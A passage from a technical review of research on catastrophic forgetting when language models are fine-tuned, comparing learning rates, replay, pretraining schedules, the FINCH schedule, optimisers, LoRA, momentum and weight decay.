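SDFT had a clear advantage only on the bar exam. With the settings chosen by the combined rule, SDFT gained 26.7 points on the exam and lost 5.4 to forgetting, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Mathematics scores fell by about 2 points with SDFT and 19 with SFT. SDFT also had a wider range of learning rates between mild and catastrophic forgetting, which makes a bad choice less harmful. But SDFT still caused severe forgetting at high rates, and it took about 1.9 times as much computation to train.

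The settings mattered as much when the model learned two tasks in sequence. When SFT was used to train the model on Science and then on ToolUse, both with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 32, the model scored well on ToolUse but lost much of what it had learned about Science. With the learning rate lowered to 10⁻⁵ and the batch size to 16 for ToolUse, SFT preserved Science performance about as well as SDFT did.

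Good retention therefore does not require on-policy training, although on-policy training seems to make retention less sensitive to the settings. Joshi and colleagues did not repeat the reinforcement learning experiments in *RL's Razor*, which already compared the best of many settings for each method, so the advantage it found for reinforcement learning may be real for those tasks. The steep drop in retention that Shenfeld and colleagues saw near the maximum SFT score also agrees with the Science results, where the last 2.2 points of gain came with the most forgetting per point.

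### Replay with text from the model itself

Marek and colleagues used replay to avoid the long training that low learning rates require. But few developers release their pretraining data, so people who fine-tune released models usually can't replay it.

Marek and colleagues solved this by having the model write the old data itself. Given only the marker that opens a document, a language model generates text that resembles its pretraining data. They generated this text before fine-tuning and trained on the combined loss

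L = L_new + c L_replay

where c sets the strength of replay. L_replay can be the usual next-token loss on the generated text. It can also be the KL divergence between the original and current models' predictions on that text, which directly penalises changes in output.

In a simple test, a model with two million weights learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. With ordinary training, each new task erased the earlier ones, but the model kept all of them when it also trained on examples of the earlier tasks that it had generated itself. In a model of 205 million weights that learned from mathematical text, generated text was about as effective as real pretraining data at preventing forgetting.

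Marek and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. The KL penalty almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, whether the replayed text came from the model itself or from another model's pretraining data. Using the next-token loss on the other model's data made forgetting worse than using no replay at all. They suggest that the next-token loss forced the model to learn a second new kind of text, while the KL penalty only trained it to keep its old predictions.

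### Limited capacity

Replay cannot help a model that has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with six million weights could store about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They pretrained one model of that size on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty. The model pretrained on less text learned Spanish without getting worse at English, while the other could improve at Spanish only by losing English, and the strength of the penalty determined how much of each it learned or lost.

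Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, as would be expected if the larger models had more spare capacity. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models did not reach the target loss on Spanish.

How much this matters for models in normal use is unclear, because most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights. Some small released models were trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, so they may be close to their limit. But a model at its limit would forget at any learning rate, and Joshi and colleagues found settings that let models with 7 and 14 billion weights learn Science and ToolUse with little forgetting. For those models and tasks, forgetting depended more on the settings than on capacity.

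### A lower rate that did more damage

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, report a result that seems to contradict the rest. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, which had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions that included exploratory reasoning before the answer. After one epoch, its IFEval score had fallen from 64.2% to 54.3% at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and to 40.5% at 10⁻⁵. The lower rate also led to worse results on programming, general knowledge and truthfulness.

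They attribute this to the slower run not having trained for long enough. In a run of eight epochs at 5 × 10⁻⁵, most scores fell and then recovered, often to above their starting level. An early checkpoint from such a run therefore looks more damaged than a later one.

If unequal progress is the cause, results should depend on how far a run has progressed, regardless of its learning rate. The sum of the learning rates over all steps so far roughly measures this progress. The sums below are estimates that assume each run's learning rate warmed up over the first 10% of steps, then followed a cosine curve to zero at the end of the run. MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems. The last column gives the percentage of answers that a judge model rated helpful on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

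| Run | Sum of learning rates | MATH500, % | IFEval, % | Helpful answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0 | 77.8 | 64.2 | 94.4 |
| Eight-epoch run, step 20 | 0.00016 | 68.2 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| 10⁻⁵, one epoch | 0.0004 | 82.2 | 40.5 | 61.6 |
| Eight-epoch run, step 40 | 0.00064 | 88.1 | 45.4 | 77.9 |
| 10⁻⁵, two epochs | 0.0008 | 88.9 | 41.6 | 63.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵, one epoch | 0.002 | 90.5 | 54.3 | 79.3 |
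| Eight-epoch run, step 80 | 0.0024 | 90.6 | 58.2 | 81.4 |
| Eight-epoch run, end | 0.016 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 96.0 |

On all three tests, the results of the one-epoch run at 10⁻⁵ fall between those of the eight-epoch run at steps 20 and 40, as expected from its sum of learning rates. The one-epoch run at 10⁻⁵ stopped near the bottom of the dip, while the one at the higher rate had already passed it.

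After two epochs at 10⁻⁵, the model's mathematics scores nearly matched those at step 40 of the eight-epoch run, which allows a closer comparison. Scores on programming, graduate-level science and general knowledge differed by at most half a point. The gap on IFEval was 3.8 points, compared with 13.8 after one epoch at each rate, so unequal progress explains most of the original IFEval difference. It does not explain why the share of helpful answers was still 14 points lower at the lower rate. That difference comes from a single run at the lower rate, and the two checkpoints were at different stages of their schedules.

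During the dip, the model may score low on IFEval because it cannot finish its answers, rather than because it has forgotten how to follow instructions. At step 20 of the eight-epoch run, its IFEval answers averaged 28,300 tokens, against 3,700 before fine-tuning and a limit of 32,768, so many must have reached the limit or come close to it. By the end of training, the average was back to 3,800 tokens. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model first imitates the length of the worked solutions and only later learns to use the reasoning in them.

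Training longer does not always restore the old ability. Under the same eight-epoch recipe, Granite-4.1-8B's IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and recovered only to 42.3%, although its mathematics improved greatly. The smallest Qwen3 model tested, with 1.7 billion weights, showed little or no improvement on any benchmark. The learning rate could also be set too high. A constant rate of 10⁻⁴ for 16 epochs eventually lowered Qwen3-14B's scores on most tests, including mathematics.

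Ren and colleagues also compared three runs with the same learning rate and 640 updates each. Training on 2,560 examples for eight epochs in batches of 32 gave an IFEval score of 63.4%. A single pass over 20,480 examples with the same batch size gave 59.8%. Training on all 20,480 examples for eight epochs in batches of 256 gave 68.9%. The first run outscored the second by repeating a smaller set of examples, so neither the step count nor the sum of learning rates fully measures progress. The third run used both larger batches and more data than the first, so its higher score can't be attributed to batch size alone.

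Recovery may be less likely when fine-tuning disturbs a model's earlier training to follow instructions. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 published models that others had fine-tuned for mathematics or programming. The eight mathematics models solved 56.0% of a set of competition problems, compared with 11.3% for the originals, but their average IFEval score fell from 71.3% to 52.7%. For the programming models, it fell from 75.0% to 45.1%. The paper did not vary the learning rate, so a lower one might have prevented some of these losses. Still, the results show that a model can get much better at reasoning without recovering its ability to follow instructions.

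## Experiments on learning-rate schedules, in pretraining and in fine-tuning

A learning rate of 10⁻⁵ is usually only the peak of a schedule, and how the rate rises and falls around that peak may matter too. The schedule used in pretraining also affects how much the model later forgets.

### Catastrophic overtraining

More pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, an effect that Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took several publicly released checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining, fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, and chose the learning rate for each by its score on that task. The model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval,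 a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on the science questions of ARC. This put it roughly level with a checkpoint that had half as much pretraining.

The effect depends on the task and the model. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, extra pretraining kept improving its score on the new task, but the model also lost more of its old abilities. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it lost more than the extra pretraining had added. Models with 7 billion weights showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger models may not have trained for long enough to show a decline.

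Checkpoints from a single pretraining run differ in learning rate as well as in the number of tokens they were trained on. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and gave each its own cosine schedule ending at zero. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the damage grew steadily with the amount of pretraining. The damage also grew with pretraining when they fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate, and at higher rates, more pretraining began to make the final model worse after fewer tokens. They also chose the best rate for each new task, but on four of six tasks the models with the most pretraining still ended up worse at predicting pretraining text than models with less.

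They also analysed a network that multiplies two d × d matrices, which learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But it also gives later noise something new to disturb. If the noise in each weight has variance γ², the net change in the loss after adding noise is about

2dγ²σ − σ²

With d = 10 and γ = 0.1, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1 and adds 0.2 through noise, so the loss falls overall. Learning a feature of strength 0.1 lowers the loss by only 0.01 and adds 0.02 through noise, so the loss rises overall. Late pretraining mostly adds weak features, so beyond some point it increases the later damage more than it improves the model. They prove a similar result for fine-tuning when the new task needs sufficiently different feature strengths.

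### Does lowering the pretraining rate cause it?

Rofin and colleagues put much of the blame on learning-rate decay during pretraining. In gradient descent with learning rate η, the limit on sharpness is 2/η, so lowering η allows sharpness to rise further. Most schedules lower the rate gradually as the token count rises, which makes the effects of decay and token count hard to separate. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule separates them better because it holds the rate constant for most of pretraining and lowers it only near the end.

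SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and Apertus, with 8 billion, both used this kind of schedule. In both models, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps at fixed learning rates. Like sharpness, forgetting and feature drift stayed roughly level across checkpoints from the millions of pretraining steps at a constant rate, then rose in checkpoints saved after the developers began lowering the rate.

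This is a strong correlation, since the developers chose when to decay the learning rate for reasons unrelated to sharpness. But it isn't proof, because developers often introduce better data during the final phase, so the data mixture may have changed at the same time as the rate. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot claim causality.

Their direct test did not reproduce the rise in sharpness. They trained a SmolLM3 checkpoint from before the learning-rate decay for another 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second thousand steps. Sharpness followed a similar course in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suggest that the different training data may have affected the result, or that 2,000 steps were too few. Both are possible, and the test was very short compared with the 3.8 million steps the original run had taken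 to reach that checkpoint.

The small models that Springer and colleagues trained also suggest that learning-rate decay is not the whole explanation. All of them ended at a learning rate of zero, yet those with more pretraining still forgot more. However, a longer cosine schedule has more steps at low rates, which might give sharpness more time to rise. Limited capacity, which Marek and colleagues emphasise, could also contribute to the forgetting.

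### Pretraining with less decay, or none

Watts and colleagues pretrained models of 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens, varying only the length of the final learning-rate decay, and then fine-tuned them on computer code. Decaying over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best trade-off between learning code and keeping the pretraining loss low. In a separate set of runs, higher peak learning rates also steadily improved this trade-off, even beyond the point where they made the base model worse. Unlike the SmolLM3 result, these differences can hardly come from a change in the data, so they are good evidence that the pretraining schedule itself affects forgetting, at least in small models.

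Higher peak learning rates and shorter decays also reduced the damage from quantisation, which rounds each weight to a coarser value to save memory. Rounding uses no gradients or fine-tuning data, so at least some of the benefit must come from the flatter model being less sensitive to changes in its weights, rather than from fine-tuning taking a gentler path.

Watts and colleagues also found that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which steers training toward flat regions, kept much of its benefit when used only during the decay phase. This added about 10% to training compute, compared with about 100% for using SAM throughout. In their experiment with a billion-weight model, the SAM version scored slightly lower on benchmarks before quantisation (42.9 against 43.2) but lost 40% less performance when quantised to 4 bits.

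Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, removed the decay altogether. They pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion weights with a constant rate after warm-up, and compared them with models whose rate fell to zero or to a tenth of its peak. In some experiments they added mid-training, an extra stage on selected data between pretraining and SFT. They then tried a wide range of SFT learning rates for every model and kept the best. The table gives the constant-rate model's average score minus that of the best model with any decay, in points:

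| Model and training | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, pretraining only | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B, pretraining only | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B, with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The gains after SFT are small but appear in all six comparisons. Among the 8B models with mid-training, the one that scored best before SFT was trained at a constant learning rate until mid-training, when the rate decayed. After SFT, it scored 2.5 points below the model whose learning rate never decayed.

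These results do not measure forgetting, because Yano and colleagues used different sets of benchmarks before and after SFT. They attribute the advantage to flatness. The models with learning-rate decay were two to three times as sharp as those without, and sharpness had a correlation of −0.71 with the score after SFT across the 1B models, though there were only seven of them. A simpler explanation is also possible. Lowering the rate at the end of training usually produces a quick improvement, and a model that has not had it may get some of it from fine-tuning at a much lower rate. That model could then gain more from SFT without retaining old abilities any better.

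### Warm-up

Adam's running averages start at zero when fine-tuning begins. After Adam corrects for this, the average gradient on the first step is just the first gradient, and Adam divides it by its absolute size. Nearly every weight therefore moves by the full learning rate, regardless of its gradient's size, based on a single batch. A linear warm-up over 20 steps cuts that first move to a twentieth. Warm-up also keeps the rate low during the period when features drifted fastest in Rofin and colleagues' runs.

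It is doubtful that warm-up gives much lasting protection against forgetting. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) took models with 405 million weights that had completed one full pretraining schedule and trained them further on new English text or on German. They compared no warm-up with warm-ups over 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the run. Without warm-up, the loss on both old and new text briefly spiked. Models with shorter warm-ups forgot and learned faster at first, but after 50 billion tokens the losses were nearly the same for all warm-up lengths.

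Those 50 billion tokens took about 22,000 steps. The 1% warm-up lasted more than 800 steps, longer than many whole fine-tuning runs. Joshi and colleagues' bar exam runs, for example, had at most 188 updates. A short run may end before the model recovers from a bad start, so warm-up could matter more in short runs than these results suggest.

### Lower rates for earlier layers

A schedule can also vary between layers. In 2018, Howard and Ruder introduced ULMFiT, a method for turning language models into text classifiers. It set each layer's learning rate to that of the layer above divided by 2.6. Howard and Ruder reasoned that early layers hold general features of language, which most tasks can use unchanged, while later layers need to specialise. ULMFiT also began by training only the last layer, then unfroze the others one by one.

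The rule suited a network with a few layers. In a 36-layer model, the same factor would make the first layer's learning rate about 10¹⁴ times smaller than the last layer's, effectively freezing much of the network. Later work on BERT searched for a suitable rate for every layer. Prashant and colleagues point out that this becomes impractical in modern models, since a 36-layer Qwen3 would need 25 to 30 separate settings and testing each combination requires a complete fine-tuning run.

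### Raising the rate again in continued pretraining

Developers sometimes continue pretraining on hundreds of billions of new tokens, for example to add a language. If the original schedule ended at a very low learning rate, the model learns slowly from the new data unless developers raise the rate again. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) named this increase re-warming.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the effects of re-warming, or raising the learning rate again, on models that had finished pretraining at 3 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the peak rate. Continuing at that low rate caused the least forgetting when the models trained on either of two new datasets. Raising the rate and letting it decay again gave clearly better results on the new data but caused more forgetting, and higher new peaks increased both learning and forgetting. On the new English text, a model kept at the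 old peak rate without decay learned less than one kept at the low rate.

Replaying old text during training made up for most of the forgetting. With batches containing 5% old text for the English dataset and 25% for the German one, the re-warmed models performed about as well on average as models trained from scratch on all the data. The same approach worked for a model with 10 billion weights on the English data.

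Re-warming combines two things that seem to increase forgetting: a model made sharp by decay and a return to large steps. Ibrahim and colleagues propose avoiding it with an "infinite" schedule, in which the rate falls from its peak to a moderate value and stays there as long as data keep arriving. To produce a model for release, developers briefly decay the rate on a copy, then resume training from the version before the decay. DeepSeek similarly continued training from a checkpoint that had not been through decay. With 30% replay over 6 trillion tokens, the model became much better at programming and kept most of its ability in ordinary language.

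*Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) compared this kind of infinite schedule with repeated re-warming when the new data differ strongly from the old. The language model had 570 million weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens each of English web text, code and German, in that order. The infinite schedule did better on language benchmarks and in similar experiments with image models. However, its constant rate is lower than the peak that re-warming returns to, so some of the advantage may come from smaller steps on the new data rather than from avoiding the rise and fall.

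### A learning rate that follows the loss

In ordinary fine-tuning, the learning rate is highest soon after warm-up, when the model is still bad at the new task. Prashant and colleagues argue that this is the most dangerous time for large steps. Their schedule, FINCH, starts with a low rate and raises it as the loss falls.

It comes from a limit on how much a single step of SGD can increase the loss on old tasks. If L is the loss on the current batch, the increase is at most

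C₁η√L + C₂η²L

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. For small learning rates, the first term dominates.

The first assumption in the proof is that the inputs, the weights, and the slopes and curvatures of the activation functions are all bounded. The chain rule then limits how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. For any input and any answer, the answer's log-probability has a gradient of length at most G and a curvature of at most H. The logits, the raw outputs before conversion to probabilities, have a sensitivity of at most M.

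The second part of the proof considers one update, which moves the weights by η times the batch gradient g. By Taylor's theorem, the log-probability of any old answer changes by at most

ηG‖g‖ + ½η²H‖g‖²

Forgetting in that step is therefore limited by the length of the new task's gradient.

It remains to show that a low loss means a short gradient. For one token, the gradient is the sensitivity of the logits multiplied by p − q, the difference between the model's probabilities and the target probabilities. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits the total size of this difference to the square root of twice the KL divergence of p from q. This divergence is never larger than the cross-entropy loss. Averaging over the tokens and examples in the batch gives

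‖g‖ ≤ M√(2L)

Substituting this into the previous limit gives the result, with C₁ = √2GM and C₂ = HM².

The limit in the last part of the argument is loose for tokens the model already predicts well. If the correct token has a probability of 0.5, the total difference between p and q is 1, close to the limit of 1.18. At a probability of 0.99, the difference is 0.02 and the limit is 0.14. The true gradient therefore shrinks faster than √L as the model fits the data more closely.

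To keep the first term constant throughout training, the rule sets

η = κ/√L

where κ is a constant that sets how much each step may change the model. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1. In practice, Prashant and colleagues use a moving average of recent losses and cap the rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the rate is 10⁻⁵ at a loss of 1, it reaches the cap when the loss has fallen to 0.04.

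The limit on total forgetting over T steps is proportional to Tκ. This doesn't explain why smaller steps would reduce forgetting if training continues until the model has learned the task, because halving κ may require twice as many steps. The limit also covers the worst possible old example, so it doesn't show that high-loss batches cause more forgetting.

The biggest gap is that the proof concerns SGD while the experiments use AdamW, as Prashant and colleagues acknowledge. The proof depends on SGD taking smaller steps when the gradient is smaller, a connection that Adam largely removes. The proof is therefore better treated as motivation for the schedule than as an explanation of its results.

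Those results are still good. The table gives Qwen3-4B's score on each new task, followed by its average change in percentage points on four older benchmarks. The Galician score is the share of comparisons the fine-tuned model won against the original, adjusted for ties.

| New task (score before) | Standard SFT | Low fixed peak rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors (53.5) | 83.5, −9.6 | 65.8, −1.5 | 83.3, +0.1 |
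| Chemistry (29.2) | 62.5, −10.9 | 56.7, +0.6 | 65.0, −1.6 |
| Galician (50.0) | 89.0, −14.3 | 77.5, −0.7 | 90.0, −2.4 |

On the task about invented authors, models trained with FINCH learned as much as those trained with standard SFT, with no average drop on the old benchmarks. On the other two tasks, models trained at the low learning rate retained slightly more than those trained with FINCH but learned much less. Over three tasks and two models, the total drop on the old benchmarks was 61.9 points with standard SFT and 3.9 with FINCH.

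Methods that give less weight to unlikely tokens did poorly on the invented authors. Lin and colleagues' method reached only 62.5%, probably because the unlikely tokens are the new names and facts the model has to learn. FINCH leaves these tokens at full weight in the loss and takes smaller steps while they are still hard to predict.

The choice of baselines and the short training runs weaken the comparison with fixed schedules. Prashant and colleagues chose the standard learning rate purely by its score on the new task, and the low rate as the highest one that kept average forgetting under 2 points on validation benchmarks. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, choosing a rate by new-task score alone sometimes meant accepting a lot of forgetting for the last point or two. Prashant and colleagues' runs all had at most five epochs, and a low rate might have come closer to 83% with more steps.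 The baselines also don't include a schedule that raises the rate over time regardless of the loss, so it is unclear how much adapting the rate to the loss contributes.

Limiting the length of the gradient did not work as well as changing the learning rate. On the invented authors, lowering the maximum length from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average drop only from 9.6 to 8.3 points. At 0.0001, the drop was still 4.6 points, and the model learned little, scoring 58.5%. This is expected with Adam, which largely cancels any change in the overall scale of the gradients.

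FINCH also preserved truthfulness better than standard SFT. After learning about the invented authors, the model lost 2.6 points on TruthfulQA with FINCH and 13.9 with standard SFT. Its ability to recognise made-up answers improved by 3.3 points with FINCH but fell by 9.8 with standard SFT. With both methods, the model's stated confidence became less reliable for judging whether its answers were right. The Brier score, which measures this error, rose by 9.1 points with FINCH and 14.7 with standard SFT.

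## Experiments on language models: optimiser, momentum and weight decay

Most of the language-model experiments so far used AdamW for fine-tuning, often on models also pretrained with AdamW. But the developers of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek have pretrained large models with a newer optimiser, Muon, and fine-tuning such a model with a standard recipe means switching to AdamW. Liu and colleagues tested whether this switch affects forgetting.

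### Matching the pretraining optimiser

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. Like SGD with momentum, it accumulates past gradients, which for a weight matrix form another matrix. This matrix stretches its inputs along several separate directions, each by an amount called a singular value. Muon makes the singular values roughly equal before it applies the update, so directions with weak gradients change about as much as directions with strong ones. Adam instead evens out the changes to individual weights.

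Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2-small, a model with about 123 million weights, on 8 billion tokens of web text, once with AdamW and once with Muon. They then fine-tuned each version with AdamW, Muon and SGD on instructions (Alpaca), mathematics (MetaMathQA) and programming (Magicoder).

For every learning rate, they saved checkpoints at intervals and measured each one's loss on web text, to track forgetting, and on the new task, to track learning. For mathematics, they used four learning rates and saved a checkpoint every 300 steps, which gave about 80 checkpoints per optimiser. They then dropped any checkpoint that another from the same optimiser matched or beat on both losses. The losses of the remaining checkpoints form a curve, the Pareto frontier, which shows the least forgetting the optimiser achieved at each level of learning.

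On all three tasks, AdamW gave the best curve for the model pretrained with AdamW, and Muon did so for the model pretrained with Muon. This reversal is the strongest part of the evidence, because an optimiser that was better at fine-tuning in general would have done best on both models.

Models trained with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more for the same amount of learning. This version of SGD used momentum of 0.9 and rescaled each layer's update so that the typical change to a weight was 0.2η, where η is the learning rate. In image models, SGD may do badly because it moves the layers with the largest gradients furthest. The rescaling rules out that explanation here, so the cause must be how SGD distributes the change within each layer.

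The only test on a larger model used Llama-2-7B, which Meta had pretrained with AdamW. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on MetaMathQA for one epoch, and AdamW again gave the best trade-off. They had no suitable Muon-pretrained model of that size, so they could not test whether Muon would do best on one. AdamW may therefore have won at this size for reasons unrelated to matching the pretraining optimiser.

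Fine-tuning with the optimiser used in pretraining also does not guarantee the best final model. Before fine-tuning, the Muon version of GPT-2 had a much lower loss on mathematics than the AdamW version (3.20 against 3.51). After each was fine-tuned with its own optimiser, the Muon version had a slightly worse trade-off on mathematics, though a clearly better one on instructions. Liu and colleagues suspect that Muon memorises examples before it has learned the patterns in them. When they trained new models on text in which about half the passages had their tokens shuffled, Muon's model predicted 65.0% of tokens correctly in the shuffled passages and 88.9% in the intact ones, compared with 55.8% and 90.1% for AdamW's model.

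### Why a matching update might do less damage

Liu and colleagues start from the second-order estimate of forgetting, ½ΔᵀHΔ, and simplify it for a single layer. The gradient for a layer's weight matrix is the product of two vectors: the layer's input x and the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. They approximate the Hessian H by averaging products of such gradients over the pretraining text, and assume that the curvature depends mainly on the inputs. For a change ΔW in the layer's weights, the rise in the old loss is then roughly proportional to

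½ × average of ‖ΔW x‖²

An update therefore does little damage if it barely changes the layer's output on old text. The size of that change depends on both the update and the pattern of activity in x.

If Adam is treated as moving every weight by the same amount, it achieves a given first-order improvement on the new task with the smallest possible change to any single weight. Muon achieves it with the smallest possible limit on how much the update can stretch any input vector. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs, the input vector has length 1, and Adam changes each weight by 0.001. If one input carries all the activity, each output changes by 0.001. If the activity is spread evenly, each input is 0.1 and the changes to an output can add up to 0.01. Adam's update is therefore safest when activity is concentrated in a few inputs, while Muon's limit is the same however the activity is spread.

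The activations in the two kinds of model fit this account. Liu and colleagues measured how concentrated each layer's activity was and found that AdamW produced much sparser activity than Muon, especially in the inputs to layers. They argue that each optimiser tends to produce activations on which its own updates have limited effect. They built two more optimisers to test this, and both produced the predicted sparsity.

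The link from sparsity to forgetting has less support. Liu and colleagues prove that matching is close to optimal, but only up to an unspecified constant factor and under strong assumptions about activations, so the theorem can't predict how much matching helps. They also didn't vary a model's sparsity while keeping its pretraining optimiser the same, and the weights of the model pretrained with Muon had more evenly distributed singular values than the other model's. The theorem predicts that other optimisers similar to Adam, such as Lion, should work well on models pretrained with AdamW.

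### LoRA and full fine-tuning

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), whose title states the common view of LoRA, Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. LoRA multiplies its low-rank addition by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a user-chosen constant. Biderman and colleagues found that raising the rank helped only if they also raised α to 2r. The size of a LoRA update thus depends on α as well as on the learning rate, so learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning are not directly comparable.

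Liu and colleagues used α = 2r when they reproduced the 2024 result on Llama-2-7B. The result depended on choosing each method's learning rate by its mathematics score alone. At lower learning rates, full fine-tuning tended to learn more and forget less than LoRA.

Choosing learning rates by performance on the new task also affected the comparison between LoRA ranks. Rank 64 appeared to forget more than rank 256, mainly because training at rank 256 failed at the highest learning rate, so its best rate was a lower one. On GPT-2, where the comparison covered all learning rates, higher ranks generally gave better trade-offs between learning and forgetting, which is evidence against the idea that low rank itself protects old abilities.

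LoRA may still be a reasonable choice for someone who tunes only for the new task and never tests old abilities, because it forgot less under those conditions. When the learning rate search also measured forgetting, full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA in these experiments.

Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning when they trained a model of 205 million weights on 10 million tokens of mathematical text until the validation loss began to rise. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for both methods. This was probably too low for LoRA, since the rates Liu and colleagues searched for LoRA were 5 to 20 times as high as those for full fine-tuning. The experiment shows that learning little does not guarantee forgetting little, but it does not show which method is better when both are well tuned.

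### Momentum

In image classifiers, momentum affected results almost entirely through the effective learning rate. There is much less evidence on language models, and the most direct experiment on momentum and forgetting used a tiny network trained from scratch.

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, define forgetting without referring to an old task. At a chosen point in training, they make many copies of the network and train each for 40 more steps on targets drawn from its own predictions. These targets contain no new information, so any difference between the copies' average prediction and the original network's counts as forgetting.

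They applied this measure to a network with one hidden layer as it learned to fit 40 noisy points from a sine curve. With higher momentum, the network forgot more on average, and the amount it forgot oscillated more widely over successive updates. Training was most efficient at a momentum of 0.9, but a different setting produced the least forgetting.

Sanati and colleagues do not appear to have held the effective learning rate fixed, since they list a single learning rate of 0.1. With ordinary SGD, raising momentum from 0 to 0.9 would raise the effective learning rate from 0.1 to 1, which could by itself explain the increase in forgetting. However, they describe the optimiser as SGD but list it as Adam in their settings, and the effective-rate formula does not apply to Adam.

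If the optimiser was SGD, momentum could also have contributed directly to the oscillations. In a linear model, SGD with momentum m overshoots and oscillates along a direction of curvature h when ηh exceeds (1 − √m)². At m = 0.9 and η = 0.1, this happens when h exceeds about 0.026. Plain SGD with the same effective learning rate of 1 oscillates only when h exceeds 1. Two runs with equal effective learning rates can therefore behave differently when steps are large.

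For language models, the more relevant setting is Adam's β₁. Increasing it raises Adam's stability limit, from 2/η at β₁ = 0 to 38/η at β₁ = 0.9, without multiplying the total step. If overshooting causes some of the forgetting, a higher β₁ might reduce forgetting, the opposite of what Sanati and colleagues found for momentum. Liu and colleagues kept β₁ at 0.9 in all their AdamW runs, so their results do not test this prediction, and there is little direct evidence on how β₁ affects forgetting in fine-tuning.

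Pretraining experiments show that language models can learn without momentum if batches are small enough. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.3 billion weights using plain SGD on one sequence at a time. Its validation loss was about the same as that of a model trained using AdamW with standard settings on batches of 512. SGD did slightly worse in a model with 124 million weights, where they tuned the learning rate of both optimisers. They suggest that momentum mainly damps the oscillations caused by large steps, so it matters less when steps are small. They also found that a β₁ of 0.9 worked well at every batch size.

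These results show that momentum is not always necessary for learning, but they do not show whether a model trained without it retains more. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on mathematics problems, but measured performance only on the new task. That experiment weakens one practical argument for LoRA, its low memory use. Full fine-tuning with Adam needed 16 bytes per weight, while LoRA needed about 2. Full fine-tuning used about as little memory as LoRA when run with a batch size of one and Adafactor, a variant of Adam that stores much less information about past gradients.

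### Weight decay in pretraining

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay during pretraining and measured how well the models later learned new tasks, which they call plasticity. They trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on reasoning, common-sense and safety data.

The usual weight decay coefficient in pretraining is 0.1. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the best results came from a coefficient of 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, and 0.3 for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter. Stronger decay could improve the fine-tuned model even when it made the base model worse. Raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 1.0 in the longer-trained OLMo-2 model increased its pretraining loss from 2.61 to 2.71, but the model scored noticeably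 higher after fine-tuning.

To check whether the result depended on the fine-tuning recipe, they took four OLMo-2 models pretrained with weight decay coefficients of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. They fine-tuned each on two reasoning datasets with every combination of three learning rates, three weight decay coefficients and three batch sizes, which gave 216 fine-tuned models. Stronger weight decay in pretraining improved performance on the new task across these settings.

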